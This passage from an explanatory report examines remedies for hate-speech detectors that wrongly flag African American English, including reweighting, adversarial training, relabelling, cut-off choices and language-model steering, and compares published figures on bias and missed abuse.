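[sum over all pairs of the largest b(w, c)] + λ‖α‖

The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. BERT then trains as usual, except that its error on each tweet is multiplied by (1 + α_i).

The method can only give more weight to harmless examples that are already in the corpus. If all ten tweets with "female commentator" were labelled sexist, b would be 1 whatever the weights. This is a serious limitation here because some sports words in the corpus occur almost only in hateful tweets.

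Mozafari and colleagues tested the method on a detector trained on Waseem's two datasets combined. The figures below are average predicted probabilities from the version of their paper published in the journal *PLOS ONE*.

| | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism, before | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.6 | 4.4 points |
| Racism, after | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.7 | 2.1 points |
| Sexism, before | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 10.7 points |
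| Sexism, after | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.6 | 14.3 points |

Mozafari and colleagues computed the ratios from unrounded figures. For racism, both the ratio and the gap shrank. The original detector had classed few black-aligned tweets as racist, and there were even fewer after reweighting. Mozafari and colleagues read the tweets the original detector had flagged and found that most contained slurs such as "n\*gga" and "b\*tch".

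For sexism, the ratio also fell, which the paper describes as a reduction in bias, but the detector treated both groups worse. The average probability rose by 7.3 points for black-aligned tweets and by 3.7 points for white-aligned ones, so the gap between them grew by a third. The ratio fell because the probability for white-aligned tweets started lower and rose by a larger proportion.

Adding the two classes gives the detector's probability that a tweet is racist or sexist. With the new detector, this rose from 21.1% to 26.3% for black-aligned tweets and from 6.0% to 9.9% for white-aligned tweets. The ratio between the two groups fell from 3.5 to 2.7, but people who write in AAE would have little reason to prefer the new detector, since it rates their tweets as more likely to be hateful than the old one did.

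These figures are probabilities, so they don't show how many tweets the detector flagged. Reweighting may have moved the detector's probabilities towards the middle in general, which would raise low ones without pushing many tweets over the cut-off. Counting the flagged tweets before and after reweighting would settle this. On ordinary test tweets, reweighting also lowered F1 from 81 to 78, precision from 81 to 76 and recall from 81 to 79.

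Reweighting worked better on the 2017 Davidson dataset. The average probability of "offensive" fell from 36.0% to 19.3% for black-aligned tweets and from 14.3% to 10.6% for white-aligned ones, so both the ratio and the gap between the two groups shrank. F1 fell from 91 to 86. Mozafari and colleagues infer from this larger drop in F1 that the links between word pairs and labels were stronger in that dataset, which may partly explain the better result.

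### Hiding the dialect from the detector

Another approach is to stop a detector from using dialect at all. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this with adversarial training, which makes two parts of a system compete. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, while an adversary uses them to guess whether it is in AAE. The adversary trains to guess better, and the encoder trains to minimise

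0.05 × (classifier's error) + 0.95 × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50–50)

If this worked perfectly, the numbers would contain what the classifier needs to recognise abuse but nothing about dialect. Xia and colleagues trained their detectors on Founta and colleagues' tweets and on the 2017 Davidson dataset, not on the Waseem and Hovy corpus. They also tested the detectors on 20,000 AAE tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, and assumed that all of these tweets were harmless.

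| Training data | Tested on | Wrongly called abusive or offensive, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett and colleagues' tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson, 2017 | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Blodgett and colleagues' tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With Founta and colleagues' data, the method removed about a sixth of the false alarms on AAE test tweets, lowering the false-alarm rate to 17.7%. That is still about four times the 4.5% that Sap and colleagues found for white-aligned tweets with a similar detector. The new detector no longer flagged a harmless tweet that ends "need dat shower and dem calories". Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%, while F1 rose from 66.2 to 66.8.

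The method failed with the 2017 Davidson data. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets as hateful or offensive, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. The shortage of harmless test tweets doesn't explain the small rise on the 20,000 tweets from elsewhere. A more likely reason for the failure is that the training data also had almost no harmless AAE, so the encoder could not learn to separate dialect from abuse.

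Even in the successful case, much of the dialect information remained. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about 10 percentage points, and when Xia and colleagues trained for longer, the abuse classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. Some words are evidence of both AAE and abuse in this data, so removing the dialect information also removes some of the information the detector uses to identify abuse.

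Other common methods have also done little to reduce dialect bias. In 2021, researchers filtered toxicity datasets to weaken the links between words and labels, but detectors trained on the filtered data still flagged African American English disproportionately. Even with methods aimed at dialect, detectors still rated tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors.

The same researchers had more success with relabelling. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic into mainstream English. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" would become "I saw him yesterday". If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. Detectors trained on the new labels linked AAE with toxicity less strongly.

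Relabeling the tweets makes sense if many of the original labels are wrong, because a model trained to treat dialects more evenly would still learn those errors. But automatic relabeling could mark real abuse as harmless if the translator removes an insult along with the dialect, so people who know African American English should check at least a sample of the new labels.

### Changing what a flag does

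A biased detector does more harm in some uses than in others. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a detector that scores comments with the word "gay" too highly. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a cut-off, people can hardly discuss gay life there. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others. If the site publishes all the comments in one batch, the bias may have no effect on their authors.

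The cut-off score for removing a post is also a human choice. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that the widely used model toxic-bert scored African American English (AAE) text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average, and argues that a seemingly neutral cut-off turns such scores into discrimination. For example, if a harmless post scores 0.30 in standard English and 0.54 in AAE, a cut-off of 0.5 removes only the AAE version. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 leaves both versions up, but also leaves up an insult that scores 0.57.

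A platform could equalize the false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for AAE alone. It would then have to guess the dialect of every post, and the guess would depend partly on the same words that raise the toxicity score. If someone switched between AAE and standard English, the platform would apply different cut-offs to their posts.

Human review avoids automatic deletion, but it is expensive when most flags are wrong. In the worked example where 1% of tweets were sexist, moderators would read about 11 flagged black-aligned tweets for every sexist one they found, compared with about 7 for white-aligned tweets. Moderators who don't know AAE could also repeat the annotators' mistakes. Appeals can correct some of those mistakes, but only after moderators have removed the post.

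As a simpler precaution, Davidson and colleagues advise against using any of the five datasets they tested, including the Waseem and Hovy corpus, to detect abuse on real platforms, and especially to punish users. They still consider all five valuable for academic research. They also doubt that one detector can suit every community, because communities have different norms of speech. Their advice is easy to follow for this corpus because its sexism labels are disputed, nearly all its racist tweets are no longer on Twitter, and better data is now available for building a detector.

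### Remedies for language models

Language models can be corrected without retraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. The researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal numbers for the AAE and standard English versions of 7,000 tweets. Adding a multiple of this difference at four layers made all six models more likely to continue an AAE text in AAE. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, and the models stayed largely fluent in standard English.

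That is promising for writing tools, but it isn't yet a remedy for hate-speech detection, because the study steered how models continue a text, not how they classify one. Researchers would have to test whether the same adjustment reduces false alarms on AAE, and whether it also makes detectors miss abuse.

*When to Invoke* (2026) proposes FairToT, a method for judgements about implicit hate. It puts different group names into the same sentence and compares the probability of hate the model gives each version with the probability it gives when the name is left blank. If the probabilities vary too much, the system prompts the model again with instructions designed to correct the difference. This could catch a model that passes a remark about Christians but flags the same remark about Muslims. It would not catch dialect bias unless someone also rewrote the sentence in another dialect.

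Developers need to know which posts cause the errors before they choose a remedy. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. But 8 of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the researchers compared identical wording, the differences in false positives between groups shrank towards zero, though differences in missed hate remained.

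Adding more neutral sentences about Black people would probably help such a model little. Better handling of reclaimed slurs and quotation would help more. Another model, MiniMax, misclassified 27 of 173 posts (16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it, although its written explanations mentioned the quotation. These errors were about equally common for all groups, so checking only for group bias would miss them.

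### Does protecting dialect let abuse through?

A detector that flags fewer tweets in African American English (AAE) may miss more of the abuse written in it. Sap and colleagues tested a detector trained on Founta and colleagues' data, and their results give a rough idea of this trade-off. The detector missed 4.2% of the abusive, hateful or spam tweets in AAE, compared with 30.5% of the white-aligned ones, but its false positive rate for abuse was 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets.

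Suppose a remedy made the detector treat AAE exactly as it treats white-aligned tweets, and that 100 of 10,000 AAE tweets are abusive.

| Per 10,000 AAE tweets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets missed | 4 | 31 |
| Harmless tweets wrongly flagged | 2,574 | 446 |

The platform would miss about 26 more abusive tweets and wrongly flag about 2,130 fewer harmless ones. Most people would probably accept that if the missed tweets were rude jokes, but not if they were threats. A platform could therefore keep a low cut-off for threats and a higher one for swearing, where much of the confusion about AAE arises.

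The trade-off may also be smaller than this example suggests, because some remedies reduce one error without increasing the other much. Dixon and colleagues' extra passages narrowed the gaps between identity terms in false positives without widening the gaps in missed abuse. Mozafari and colleagues' reweighting lowered average recall by only two points. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a system in which one language model consults others that represent the targeted communities. The system found 75% of implicit hate on average, compared with 42% to 59% for ordinary prompting. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless posts classified correctly, was 0.86, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless posts. Without the consultation, scores were much lower, particularly for hate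 against women and LGBTQ people.

However, that system was tested by target group, not by dialect, and neither Xia and colleagues nor Mozafari and colleagues report recall separately for abuse written in AAE. Overall recall could fall by two points while recall on abuse written in AAE, the dialect the remedy is meant to protect, falls much further. Measuring this would require a set of abusive AAE tweets labelled by people who know the dialect, and a comparison of recall on those tweets before and after each remedy.
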